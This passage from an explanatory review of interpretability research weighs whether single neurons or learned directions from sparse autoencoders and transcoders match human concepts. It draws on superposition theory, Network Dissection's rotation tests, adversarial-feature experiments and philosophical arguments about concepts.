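3. It multiplied each direction by its entry and added up the results, to rebuild the original 512 numbers.
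4. Training adjusted the weights to make both the rebuilding error and the entries small.
5. The researchers looked at the text that made an entry positive and described what it had in common.

If *x* stands for the original activations, *x̂* for the rebuilt ones and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on for the entries, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …)

The researchers choose α, which sets how strongly training penalizes large entries. They also keep every direction at the same length, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink its entries by lengthening the directions.

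The triangle shows why this can work. When only B is present, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder that learned B's direction can rebuild them with a single entry of 1. One that learned only directions along the axes needs entries of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. As long as the concepts rarely occur together, learning the arrows themselves keeps the sum of the entries lowest.

Cunningham and colleagues found a direction in Pythia that responds almost only to apostrophes. Removing it from the activations mainly made the network less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's". The single number in the same layer that best tracked apostrophes also carried other information. In an automated test, the learned directions scored as easier to describe than single neurons or random directions, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

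Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer language network. They split its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions. Anthropic presented this as evidence that there are better things to study than individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first published in 2024, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) also lists projects that tested the method's limits, including whether autoencoders merge several concepts into one direction or miss concepts they should find.

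### The reply in defence of neurons

People who defend single neurons can accept that superposition exists and still point to neurons that have one clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons with sparse probing. They trained a simple classifier to detect a concept from a layer's activations, using only a limited number of neurons. If the limit is one, the classifier uses the single best neuron. They did this for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia networks and tested the classifiers on new text.

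Some neurons in the middle layers seem to respond to the general setting of a text. One is active on French. Another is active on the word "return" in code written in Go, but not in other programming languages that use the word. Ablating one such neuron in the smallest network, which has about 12,000 neurons, raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the largest network, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%.

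These neurons fit the theory of superposition quite well. Whether a text is in French matters for almost every word in it, so interference would cause many errors, and a network may do better to devote a whole neuron to the concept. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a concept as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. But larger networks do not simply give every concept its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found that concepts needed fewer neurons on average as networks grew, though some showed no change. They suggest that others split up. A small network might have a single neuron for capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and people shouting on the internet.

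A concept that needs several neurons can also be a combination of concepts that have one each. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons that seemed to detect different kinds of athlete. A classifier for "athlete" would do badly with any one of them and well with all of them, which looks just like superposition if you only see the scores. (On closer inspection, most of these neurons responded to a sport in general, and the hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.)

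Gurnee and colleagues were also cautious in their claims about the clean neurons. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, yet titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score. To rule out every rare second meaning a neuron might have, researchers would need to search billions of tokens.

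Learned directions have the same problem and others as well. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and a stronger penalty on its entries makes the errors larger. Norrenbrock and colleagues cite work in which networks performed noticeably worse when run on the rebuilt activations. The method also assumes that a concept is a single direction. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions that assumption, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some concepts have a more complicated shape, although sparse methods can still help find them.

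Researchers also choose the number of directions before training, so finding 4,000 directions doesn't show that a network has 4,000 concepts. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe direction doesn't respond to many apostrophes, because two other directions respond to those in words like "we'll" and "don't". The three directions could be counted as one concept or three. Automated scores for descriptions of directions don't settle the count, since they don't distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

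Some directions also have mixed meanings. Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five from an early layer of Pythia, with descriptions written by GPT-4 and scores for how well each description predicted the activations. The scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The highest-scoring description was for a direction that responds to the number 5 and, more weakly, to people's names.

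## The case that the concept is supplied by the interpreter

Whether researchers study single neurons or directions, someone has to look at the inputs that activate them most strongly and say what those inputs have in common. Usually this is a person, and sometimes it is a language model that learned its words from people. Sceptics accept the measurements showing, for example, that a neuron in the scene network fires more on photographs with lamps in them. But they question the sentence "it detects lamps", because the interpreter supplied the word "lamp".

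Mild sceptics say that people often choose the wrong label, and there is good evidence for this. Stronger sceptics say that no label is right because nothing inside the network deserves to be called a concept, but this claim needs an argument about what concepts are.

### What would count as representing a concept

Freiesleben is clear about what would change his mind. In his account, concepts allow people both to sort things and to do things. Someone with the concept of a metro can tell that both London and Munich have one. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she has never seen before, though she may have learned it only partly and still make mistakes with negative numbers.

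He says that a part represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if removing it changes the concept's role in the prediction. These conditions match the two jobs just described. A part of a network would represent addition if it became active every time the network added, and if removing it left the network unable to do sums it could do before.

Taken literally, these conditions are a little too easy to meet. A neuron that is always active is active on every lamp, and if the whole network depends on it, removing it ruins every prediction, including those that involve lamps. A lamp detector should also be inactive when there is no lamp, and removing it should mainly harm predictions that involve lamps.

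Neither condition requires anyone to have a word for the concept. Freiesleben calls a concept "human" if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and he thinks networks probably learn some concepts that no person has. He objects that evidence is missing, so he is closer to the mild sceptics than to the strong ones.

Of the three claims he judges, he is most confident that networks predict well. Theory doesn't yet guarantee this, but networks have succeeded with images, speech, text and tables in many fields. In most of the failures he mentions, the network relied on a shortcut, such as using the snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves.

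He finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. A network could tell sweaters from shoes by their shape, by pleats and shoelaces, by a fine texture that people ignore, or by background colours that happen to go with sweaters in the training photographs. Engineers routinely and successfully reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, so networks must learn more than accidents of one dataset. But this doesn't show that the reusable parts represent human concepts.

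A method called TCAV gives better evidence on that point. Researchers collect photographs with and without a concept, such as the colour red, and find the direction that best separates the two sets of activations. They then shift the activations along this direction and see whether the network's answer changes. In one network, red mattered for recognising fire engines, and in another, the concept of a woman mattered for recognising aprons. But the photographs of a concept can have more than one thing in common. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the direction for "basketball" may be the direction for "orange". The method also can't find a non-human concept, because nobody can supply photographs of it.

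Freiesleben is most critical of the claim that single neurons store these concepts. He points out that neurons' active regions overlap poorly with the labelled objects, and that removing an apparently meaningful neuron sometimes changes little. He says a network whose neurons met both his conditions would persuade him. The sentiment neuron Radford and colleagues found comes close, because it tracked the tone of reviews and changed the text the network generated. But it is only one neuron, and it was found in a type of network that may favour such neurons.

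### Pictures made to fit a neuron

An interpreter can mislabel a neuron by relying on a synthetic image made by activation maximisation. This technique starts from random pixels. The computer works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly accordingly, and repeats this many times. The resulting picture activates the neuron very strongly.

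Without added rules, the procedure can produce unrecognisable images. Researchers therefore add rules that favour natural-looking pictures, but as Räz notes, these rules can leave their own traces in the result. Part of what makes the picture recognisable therefore comes from the researchers rather than the neuron. The procedure can also get stuck on a picture that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

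Freiesleben describes three pictures made for the same neuron with slightly different starting points and goals. Viewers can see cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees in them. Pictures made to minimize a neuron's activation suggest still other concepts. The images are strange and ambiguous, and viewers expect to find human concepts in them, so they are likely to see some.

The three pictures are weaker evidence of imagination than they seem. Olah and colleagues regard this neuron as polysemantic, and if they are right, the pictures differ because the neuron responds to several things. Anyone can check this by showing the network photographs of cats, cars and bees. A single synthetic image can't show that a neuron responds to only one thing, or how it responds to ordinary inputs.

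### Labels that change with the text

Neuron 221 in BERT seemed to be about songs in one collection of text and about other things in the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues also investigated why.

The ten strongest sentences for a neuron often have something in common, partly because the four collections of text lie in different regions of the activation space. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. Within each region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten strongest are often neighbours.

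Similarly, the northernmost restaurants on a town map may all be Italian because they share a street, and the northernmost shops may all sell furniture. Both patterns are real, but "north" doesn't mean Italian food or furniture.

A few unusual sentences made this worse. One Quora question, about a word in a Dr. Dre lyric, was among the ten strongest inputs for 56 of the layer's 768 neurons. Another, asking for songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher, was among the ten strongest for 40. Sentences like these may be part of the reason neuron 221 looked like a song detector, although the problem remained when the researchers left out the 10% of sentences furthest from the rest.

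The readers were a third cause, since some of the patterns evidently depended on who was looking. One reader recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

The same study also found evidence against the sceptics. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each collection by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. They did this for 915 words and every neuron in the layer, or about 700,000 word-neuron pairs. In roughly 11,000 pairs (1.6%), the word's count rose steadily with activation in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. If the groups were in random order, this would happen in about one in 100 million pairs.

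So some neurons track something that stays the same from Quora to novels, and this finding doesn't depend on someone's interpretation of ten sentences. But it isn't clear that what they track is a concept. The words that showed the effect most often were very common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", and a neuron that merely responded to long sentences would produce some of the same results.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that some neurons may not have this problem. It studies neurons that make one specific next word more likely. That effect on the output should be more consistent than a theme in the input. The test texts for each neuron came from at least two kinds of source, but the paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text.

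### Patterns that people cannot see

A network may also rely on something that no interpreter would think of. The main evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In a famous case, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda led a network to classify it as a gibbon, though people saw no difference.

It is natural to think of this as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the noise contains patterns that really do help to predict the right answer in ordinary photographs. They tested the idea as follows:

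1. They took a collection of labelled photographs and picked a new class for each one, so that a photograph of a dog might get the class "cat".
2. They changed each photograph very slightly, until an ordinary trained network classified it as the new class.
3. They gave the changed photograph the new label. To a person, the collection now looked like unaltered pictures with wrong labels.
4. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

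In one version the new class was random, and in the other it followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, became a cat. A person who learned from the second version would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
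| Altered, new class fixed by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The lower result, 43.7%, is more convincing. When the researchers chose classes at random, the changes could have left faint visible hints of the new class, which might explain a little of the accuracy. Under the fixed rule, all the visible features matched the wrong class, and the network still did much better than guessing.

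These patterns are a problem for anyone who labels neurons. A lamp neuron might respond partly to a fine texture that occurs wherever there is a lamp. Covering the lamp with a square, as Zhou and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal this, because the square also covers the texture. Synthetic images may not help either. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which favour explanations people can follow may hide patterns that the network uses. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

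Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns are very useful. They made images that looked like noise to people but produced nearly the same activations in a trained network as real photographs. They then trained new networks on these images, with labels or with one of three methods that need no labels, such as learning to remove noise from a picture. Finally, they tested how well a simple classifier could label ordinary photographs from each new network's activations.

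When trained with labels, the networks given noise-like images reached 65% of the accuracy that ordinary photographs gave on the Tiny-ImageNet image collection. With the method based on removing noise, they reached only 14%. Images built from patterns that people can see reached 88% with labels and 86% with noise removal. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible patterns are shortcuts that suit one kind of training and capture little of what is in the picture.

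That is a reason not to call the patterns "concepts", but it doesn't make interpreting a neuron any more reliable, because a network that uses a shortcut still responds to something other than what the person interpreting it sees.

The line between human and non-human patterns may be less sharp than the experiments suggest. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some of the small patterns look meaningless alone but are entangled with visible ones, so they may be easier to interpret than they appear. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and picked the label they thought a computer would give. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

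### What philosophers conclude

Freiesleben lists Räz among those who find the evidence for concepts in single neurons compelling. This seems to overstate Räz's view, since he calls the existing methods unreliable and says that concepts are not only in individual neurons. He does think that networks learn concepts, in a deliberately undemanding sense. In his sense, a network has a concept if its activations pick out the right instances and capture some of what follows from the concept, for example that cats usually have fur and four legs.

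Every method identifies a concept through examples, which is a problem whether or not the labels are fixed in advance. If researchers match neurons against a fixed list of labels, the best match may be wrong because the right label isn't on the list. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same objection to choosing the best available explanation in science. If people may use any description they like, too many descriptions fit the same examples.

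Räz recommends checking a label with several methods that have different weaknesses, an idea he takes from biology. He also suggests building artificial datasets in which intermediate concepts, such as body parts, have labels from the start.

He also draws a comparison with colour words. Languages divide the same set of colour samples differently, and in a language with fewer colour words, all the boundaries shift. A network with limited capacity might divide up the world similarly. Its nearest equivalent to "lamp" could then have different boundaries from ours, and a person would have no reason to notice until an input fell inside one boundary but outside the other.

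Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, denies that networks have concepts. He thinks they develop "functional concept proxies", parts that serve some of a concept's functions in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts. For example, a lamp neuron could help a network tell a bedroom from a street even if nothing in the network connected lamps with electricity or with reading at night. Boge's disagreement with Räz is partly about how much the word "concept" requires, and on Boge's stricter use, even a perfectly accurate lamp neuron would only be a proxy.

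The title of Boge's paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unconscious cues. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network really is good at a scientific problem because it has proxies for features that the scientists can't recognise. The scientists would then get correct answers without understanding them.

*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) raises a different objection. On some accounts, a scientific model represents something only because people interpret it that way. In Newton's law of gravity, for example, the letter *m* stands for mass because physicists use it that way. The paper argues that nothing like this happens when people train an ordinary network. Looser accounts of representation suit networks better, but they risk making the idea trivial. The paper proposes building scientific theory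 into the network's layout, so that people would do some of the interpreting in advance.

A further doubt is that a network may handle a concept well even though no neuron or direction stands for it. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, and the reason for the choice need not be stored separately anywhere in the program. Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit.

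Other parts of a network may have a function without matching anything in the input, like a counter that tracks how many times a computer program has repeated a step. If so, a network could use information about lamps without having a lamp neuron. But this possibility is not evidence against a lamp neuron that someone has already found and tested.

### Whether a concept needs a name

A network may have the concept of a lamp even though a person had to supply the word "lamp". In many climates, a tree adds one ring a year, so the number of rings matched the tree's age long before anyone noticed this and described the rings as a record of it. Likewise, whether a neuron's activation goes up with lamps doesn't depend on what anyone calls the neuron.

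The argument that many descriptions fit the same examples also applies to people. Räz takes it from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "collection of rabbit parts". If this uncertainty showed that networks have no concepts, it would also show that the speaker has none.

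The best reply to the sceptics is that researchers can test a neuron's label on new inputs, just as linguists make progress by trying a word in new situations. If a label chosen in advance predicts how the neuron will respond to those inputs, it describes something about the neuron. Olah and colleagues met a harder test with the curve detectors, because they could build a working copy from their description.

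How much a successful prediction proves depends on the new inputs. Suppose that "lamp" and "bright patch above something dark" give the same answer for 95% of photographs. Ten new photographs chosen at random then have a 60% chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of including none on which the two labels differ. A photograph of a lamp that is switched off, or of a bright window above a dark sofa, is more informative than dozens of ordinary ones. But people have to think of the rival label before they can choose such a photograph, and they can't think of a label for a pattern they can't see.

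Even careful tests can miss a better description. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained how the networks did it, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues also say that calling something a "borzoi detector", after a breed of dog, may reflect a person's subjective choice. A label that has predicted well so far can still be too narrow, too broad or incomplete, but it is then an imperfect description rather than something the interpreter invented.

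### Concepts without human names

If networks have concepts that people lack, better tests of existing words will not be enough. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines each have some concepts the other lacks, and that even a shared word such as "sentiment" may mean something different inside a machine. It also warns that researchers want to see human concepts in networks. It proposes inventing new words for communicating with machines.

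*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) adds a new word to a language model and trains only the numbers that represent that word, until using it in a request produces a certain kind of answer. The researchers then ask the model what the word means and replace the word in requests with the model's explanation, to see whether it has the same effect.

Some explanations look wrong to people but still work. Researchers call these "machine-only synonyms". *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a new word that stood for single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, and adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question made the replies much shorter.

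A label can therefore predict what a model does without making sense to anyone. If the researchers had judged "lack" by how well it fitted the examples, they would have rejected it. However, the experiment provides no evidence about single neurons, and the concept was an ordinary human one that the researchers had chosen. It shows that a word can have unfamiliar associations inside a model, but it does not show that the model has a concept that people don't have.

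## Whether neurons match concepts better than other directions do

Even if a neuron's label is right, the neuron may be no easier to interpret than other directions in its layer. A layer of 256 neurons has infinitely many directions that combine several neurons. If most of those also respond to something recognisable, finding a neuron that responds to lamps is not evidence that training dedicated that neuron to lamps.

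Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this for two image networks, one that read handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early network for naming the objects in photographs. They collected the pictures that activated a given neuron most, using only pictures that were not used in training. They then gave every neuron in the layer a random weight, added up the weighted activations and collected the pictures with the highest totals.

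Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated individual neurons with those that most activated random directions. The digits for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. For AlexNet, the photographs for neurons and for random directions looked about equally coherent. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in its individual neurons.

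If they were right, the second half of the lamp argument would fail. Finding lamps in the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly would still show that the layer somehow separates lamps from other things, but you could find an equally good theme by picking a direction at random. The readers in the BERT study found much the same with random combinations of neurons.

The evidence was thin, though. Szegedy and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and printed only a few rows of them. They also looked only at the pictures that activated each neuron or direction most strongly, and acknowledged that this doesn't explain the response to other inputs.

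### Scoring a neuron on labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. Several of them had worked on the lamp study. They merged five collections of images into one, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, although those for scenes and textures cover the entire image. The procedure for each neuron is:

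1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold. This is the neuron's active region.
4. Compare the active region with the labelled region for every concept, using intersection over union (IoU).
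5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

The formula is:

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of the regions

Both counts include the whole collection, except for images that have no label of the same kind. If lamps cover 1,000 pixels, the active region covers 500, and 300 pixels are in both, the IoU is 300 / (1,000 + 500 − 300) = 0.25.

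To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts its neurons detected, so six lamp neurons would count once. They also asked crowd workers whether the labels described the highlighted parts of 15 images. For neurons in the last convolutional layer that people had already found interpretable, the workers accepted 71% of the procedure's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. The procedure can only choose labels from its list, and its choices are sometimes odd. For example, people described one neuron as responding to "horizontal lines", while the procedure labeled it a crosswalk detector.

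### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues then tested Szegedy's claim on an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They applied a rotation to the 256 neurons of its last convolutional layer, which gave 256 new directions at right angles to one another, each a weighted sum of all the neurons.

A rotation loses no information. The next step of the network can rotate everything back, so the network as a whole computes the same function. The rotation only changes which sums a researcher looks at.

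If a layer has two neurons, one for lamps and one for beds, rotating it by 45 degrees replaces their activations with 0.71 times their sum and 0.71 times their difference. The sum goes up for both lamps and beds, and the difference goes up for one and down for the other. You can work out the original activations from these two numbers, but neither number is a lamp detector. With 256 neurons, each new number is a weighted sum of all 256 activations. The squares of the weights add up to one, so a typical weight is only 1/16, and a lamp neuron's activation is a small part of every sum.

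The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. The two counts should have been about the same if all directions matched concepts equally well. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the count fell further as the rotation got larger.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The count dropped in both. To check that a network could learn from the rotated layer, they froze everything up to that point and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

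This work also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the pictures that most strongly activated a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but over the whole collection the direction had a lower IoU than the best single neuron.

The comparison is fairer than most in this debate. The list of concepts is incomplete and was written by people, but the same list applies to neurons and to randomly rotated directions, so it is hard to attribute the 80% drop in matched concepts after rotation to wishful labelling. The rotated directions still matched some concepts, so they aren't meaningless.

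### What a low score means

Freiesleben accepts that the match between neurons and concepts isn't random, but finds the scores unimpressive. The best examples that Bau and colleagues show have an IoU of about 0.30, which he reads as a match of only 30%. Bau and colleagues also give no reason for setting the cut-off as low as 0.04.

Some of this is an effect of the threshold, which makes each neuron's active region cover 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a neuron that is active only on that concept has an IoU of 0.5 / 5 = 0.10, the highest possible score. If the active region fell at random, the overlap would be 0.025% of the pixels and the union would be 5.475%, for an IoU of about 0.005. A score of 0.04 is nearly nine times the chance level and 40% of the maximum.

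The same arithmetic is less kind to the method when the concept is small:

| Pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of the active region that must show the concept for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 5% |

(These figures assume that the neuron is active on 0.5% of the pixels that count towards the score. This is only roughly true, because the score leaves some images out.)

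Freiesleben is too harsh about large concepts, for which an IoU of 0.30 would be impossible, but he has a much better case about small ones. A neuron can count as a detector for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels even if 92% of the neuron's active region shows other things. That overlap is still about 15 times better than chance, which is enough for comparing neurons with random directions, but most people would expect more from a "detector".

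The ceiling doesn't explain why so few neurons pass. It keeps a concept from reaching an IoU of 0.04 only if the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, which could be true only of very common things, such as a frequent colour. Freiesleben points out that in ResNet, the design with the most detectors, only a small fraction of neurons have an IoU above 0.04 with any concept. About three quarters of the concepts match no neuron. Some of the neurons that don't pass may respond to concepts that aren't on the list. Others may be polysemantic, or respond to nothing that people would recognise.

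He also notes that up to 37 neurons in ResNet match "airplane". Each might respond to a different kind of airplane, as the six lamp neurons responded to different lamps, in which case no single neuron would be the airplane detector.

Adding neurons to a layer lets it match more concepts, but only up to a point. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768, it matched many more concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons made no significant difference. They suggested that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require any more. If a shortage of neurons were the only reason for mixed responses, the number of matched concepts should have kept rising beyond 768 neurons.

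### Why training might favour neurons

If a network computes the same function after a rotation, it isn't obvious why its neurons should line up with concepts. The likely reason, given by Elhage and colleagues, is that the activation function applies a fixed rule to each neuron separately, so a rotation made before the rule can't simply be reversed after it.

In the example of two concepts stored at 45 degrees to the neurons, the network recovered both exactly only because the neurons passed on their sums unchanged. Suppose the neurons instead follow a rule that turns negative sums into zero. When only B is present, the sums of 0.71 and −0.71 become activations of 0.71 and 0, and the same readout gives 0.5 for both concepts instead of 0 for A and 1 for B. If each concept has its own neuron, B gives sums of 0 and 1, which the rule leaves unchanged.

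A network could avoid the damage by adding a constant to keep every sum positive, but then the rule would never change anything, and the layer would add no more than another round of weighted sums. When a network depends on the rule changing some sums, lining concepts up with neurons can help it avoid the damage.

Training methods can weaken the tendency. Batch normalisation, a common technique, speeds up training by rescaling each neuron's activations to a standard average and spread. When Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of their scene network, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but neurons matched significantly fewer concepts. They suggest that evening out the scales lets the network rotate its directions more easily during training, with an effect like that of the random rotation. They call this an intuition and didn't test it separately.

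Batch normalisation can't be decisive in every network, since ResNet uses it throughout and its neurons matched more concepts than those of any other design tested. ResNet's very wide last layer probably helped, because Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that another design, VGG, did best relative to the number of neurons.

### Learned directions are stronger rivals

Neurons can match concepts better than random directions do even if concepts lie in directions other than neurons, because in a layer of 256 neurons a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly any direction that might represent a concept. The more useful comparison is with directions that someone has searched for, such as those a sparse autoencoder learns. Most of these comparisons use language networks, so they don't settle what would happen in AlexNet.

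At first, learned directions seemed to match concepts much better than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 100 random directions from an autoencoder with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. The directions were significantly easier to interpret on average and scored higher for specificity in automated ratings. When the researchers read the texts that activated 50 of each, they found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

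How well a neuron seems to match a concept depends partly on which of its activations people examine. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to describe a direction from examples and another to predict from the description which new texts would activate it. Descriptions based only on the examples with the strongest activations were concise but often failed to fit the weaker ones, while those based on the whole range could become too broad to be informative. On tests of this kind, autoencoder directions score higher than neurons.

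Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much smaller gap. They put neurons through a standard set of tests designed for autoencoders. One was sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues had used on Pythia. Ye and colleagues also ran it on networks with random weights:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
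| Autoencoder directions | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Network with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Neurons do nearly as well as the other directions, but so does the untrained network, so this test isn't much evidence of how well either captures concepts. Another test penalises splitting a simple concept, such as "starts with S", over many directions. Neurons scored a perfect 0.000, against 0.087 and 0.097 for the autoencoders. The networks with random weights scored 0.007 and 0.002, so a good score doesn't require having learned the concept. Perhaps more convincingly, Ye and colleagues inspected neurons and autoencoder directions by hand and found conceptual meanings about as easily in one as in the other.

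### Circuits made of neurons

Another way to compare neurons with other directions is to count how many of each it takes to explain something the network does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the network should give "does" a higher probability than "do", because the verb agrees with "athlete".

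Researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to a network's preference for the right verb, then set all but the top contributors to their average activations. About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000, were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference. When they instead set those 200 to their average activations and left the rest unchanged, the preference almost disappeared. Circuits built from autoencoder directions were no smaller for the same performance.

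Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they measured a layer's outputs, after its weights had mixed the activations together, instead of the activations themselves. Circuits made of those outputs were about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues think this is because the fixed rule acts on each neuron's sum separately, while nothing similar acts on the mixed output. If so, the argument about the rule also holds in a modern language network. The method for estimating contributions mattered too, since with an older one neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder directions.

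A small circuit may still be hard for people to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method identified 257 neurons, from which the researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The verb result shows that a few neurons account for most of the effect, but each of them might also respond to many other things.

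### Learned directions that turn out to be neurons

Some of these other directions may closely match individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder learns to imitate a whole layer, computing the layer's output from its input through a few active directions. For each direction in 13 transcoders, they looked for a neuron with closely matching input and output weights.

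In early layers, hardly any directions matched a neuron. In late layers, matching directions were usually a minority of those the transcoder had learned, but they were active more than ten times as often as the others. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma network examined, matching directions made up 5.9% of the directions and 57.9% of the activity. In the largest, they made up 37.1% of the directions and 82.8% of the activity. Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder directions have no close counterpart among the neurons, which may be partly because they counted directions without considering how often each is active.

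Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random starting weights to see which directions appeared both times. In transcoders with about 32,000 directions, 9,800 appeared both times, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. They take this as a sign that the matching directions reflect something in the network, while many of the rest are products of the transcoder's training.

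Their largest transcoder complicates that conclusion. Training found 22,000 of its million directions twice. Of those, 10,500 matched a neuron, but no single neuron corresponds to the other 11,500. Shabalin and Piotrowski also acknowledge that one type of transcoder has a substantial number of such directions, which they didn't investigate.

Learned directions clearly beat neurons on narrow concepts. The researchers used a classifier to find the best neuron and the best transcoder direction for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The neurons scored a mean of 0.988 out of 1. But the text that most strongly activated the transcoder direction contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. A neuron can apparently help to separate a phrase from random text while responding more strongly to something else, which is another reason to distrust the near tie in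 sparse probing.

Two-word phrases, such as "social security" in Pythia, are well suited to superposition. Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons, had matching neurons for 20.1% of the phrases. Colours gave a smaller example of superposition. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons responded in one layer, but none was specific to red. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into directions that were specific to red.

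Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test to measure how distinctive the texts that activate each neuron or direction are. Neurons did about as well as transcoder directions on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the test included weaker ones. The researchers treated the positive and negative activations of one neuron as two separate detectors, which helps the neurons, and no one checked the results systematically by hand.

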